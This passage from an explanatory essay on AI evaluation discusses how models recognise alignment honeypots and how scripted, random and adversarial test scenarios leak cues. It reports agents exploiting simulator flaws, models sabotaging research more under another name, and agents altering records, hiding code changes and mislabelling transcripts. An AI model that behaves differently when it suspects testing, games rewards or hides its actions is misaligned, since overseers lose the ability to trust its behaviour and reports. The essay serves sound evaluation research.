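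It is less clear whether the imitations also taught models to recognise honeypots. Up to May 2026, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models Anthropic had trained on them, and both often remarked on being tested in the suite about blackmail, murder and framing. The imitations were modelled on a slightly different set of tests that also included blackmail and framing, so the training may have made such stories familiar. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment tests without such training, and recognition tends to increase with model size. To isolate the effect of the imitations, researchers would have to train the same model with and without them and measure recognition in both versions. The rates Kutasov and colleagues report measure misbehaviour, not recognition, so they cannot answer the question.

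### What each way of choosing scenarios leaves open

The language-model tests are the best evidence that scripted scenarios become less effective with repetition, as the airline examiners' scenarios did. Haiku 4.5 was tested on many variations of three stories, so it had many chances to notice the same features. But repetition cannot fully explain how models recognise tests, because the models tested in 2026 also recognised many situations in Anthropic's much more varied audit. They may be noticing something common to staged situations in general, such as an implausibly convenient temptation.

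Random draws remove a cue only if the designer varies it. In the mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, agents trained on random levels learned to go to the corner. Randomization also doesn't correct errors in the simulator when every draw uses the same faulty rule. In the hide-and-seek games, the rooms, walls and box shapes changed at random from game to game, but seekers still learned to surf on boxes because the rule that made it possible never changed. Randomness helped in Doom because it altered the flawed predictions themselves.

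An adversary can also use a simulator error to defeat the agent it is supposed to train. The surfing seekers did this to the hiders when they broke into shelters by a method that works only in the simulator. The hiders then used part of their limited preparation time to lock boxes so that the seekers couldn't surf on them. One of the automated-driving generators had a milder version of the problem, because some of its scenarios exceeded the acceleration limit.

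Dharna and colleagues describe another kind of loophole, found when PAIRED was tried on a simulated robot with an adversary that could change the resistance of the robot's joints during each run. The adversary appeared to tell the two learners apart, and made the task easy for the antagonist and very hard for the protagonist. This widened the gap between their scores and raised the adversary's reward, but the gap no longer measured regret and the training failed. The researchers never established how the adversary distinguished the learners, though it may have inferred which one it faced from the robot's positions. This seems to have been a different set-up from the published hopping-robot experiment, in which PAIRED worked. In the mazes, the adversary had to finish each grid before either learner entered it, so it could not favour one of them.

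These sources show that adversaries can exploit errors, but not that they usually do. None compares how often scripted, random and adversarial scenarios lead to exploits in the same simulator. It is reasonable to expect more exploits in adversarial scenarios, because an adversary searches for anything that makes the agent fail, whether a real weakness or an error in the physics.

### Remedies

Fixing the flaw worked in several of these cases, but only after someone had watched the agent and noticed the exploit. The scores did not reveal the problem, because they rose when an exploit succeeded. Other remedies are meant to work against flaws that nobody has found yet.

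Varying the cues is the easiest remedy. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary safety exercises, in which a user makes a harmful request, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed. Behaviour on the honeypots improved faster than with the plain exercises, although the effect was small. The same researchers found that Sonnet 4 was much less likely to sabotage research when the test called it Claude than when it had another name, which should not affect the choice. Names are easy to vary, but designers can deliberately vary only the cues they have noticed.

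Building scenarios from real use avoids some invented details. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute checked how well this works by collecting records of a model doing real tasks and asking models to distinguish them from test scenarios. The institute also ran the real tasks inside the test software, which helps to show whether a model's suspicion comes from the task or the software around it. However, records of ordinary work contain few emergencies, so somebody still has to add the rare event, and that addition may reveal the test.

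Even real equipment can contain artifacts that a search exploits. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady oscillating signal. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that it did not oscillate steadily. It had become a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, and would presumably have failed in a room without them.

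Using several simulators with different errors should help against exploits like box surfing, since a trick that depends on how one program handles forces is unlikely to work in another. This is mainly an inference, because none of the cases here tested it directly. Extra simulators also don't help when they all share an error, as in the example of the delivery robot whose simulators all underestimated the crowded corridor. Likewise, a second simulator with the same assumptions about engine failure would add little.

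Held-out tests designed by people have the best record for detecting exploitation, though not for preventing it. The held-out parts of the audit showed that training on imitations had raised the score more than it had improved the model. In the summer of 2026, after Claude models had largely stopped failing the original blackmail tests, Anthropic published new simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Developers using only the old tests would have missed these failures.

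Held-out tests lose their value with use. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail scenario, so that the models could not have read about it, but later models may have. Designers therefore need to replace held-out tests regularly and avoid training on them when a model fails.
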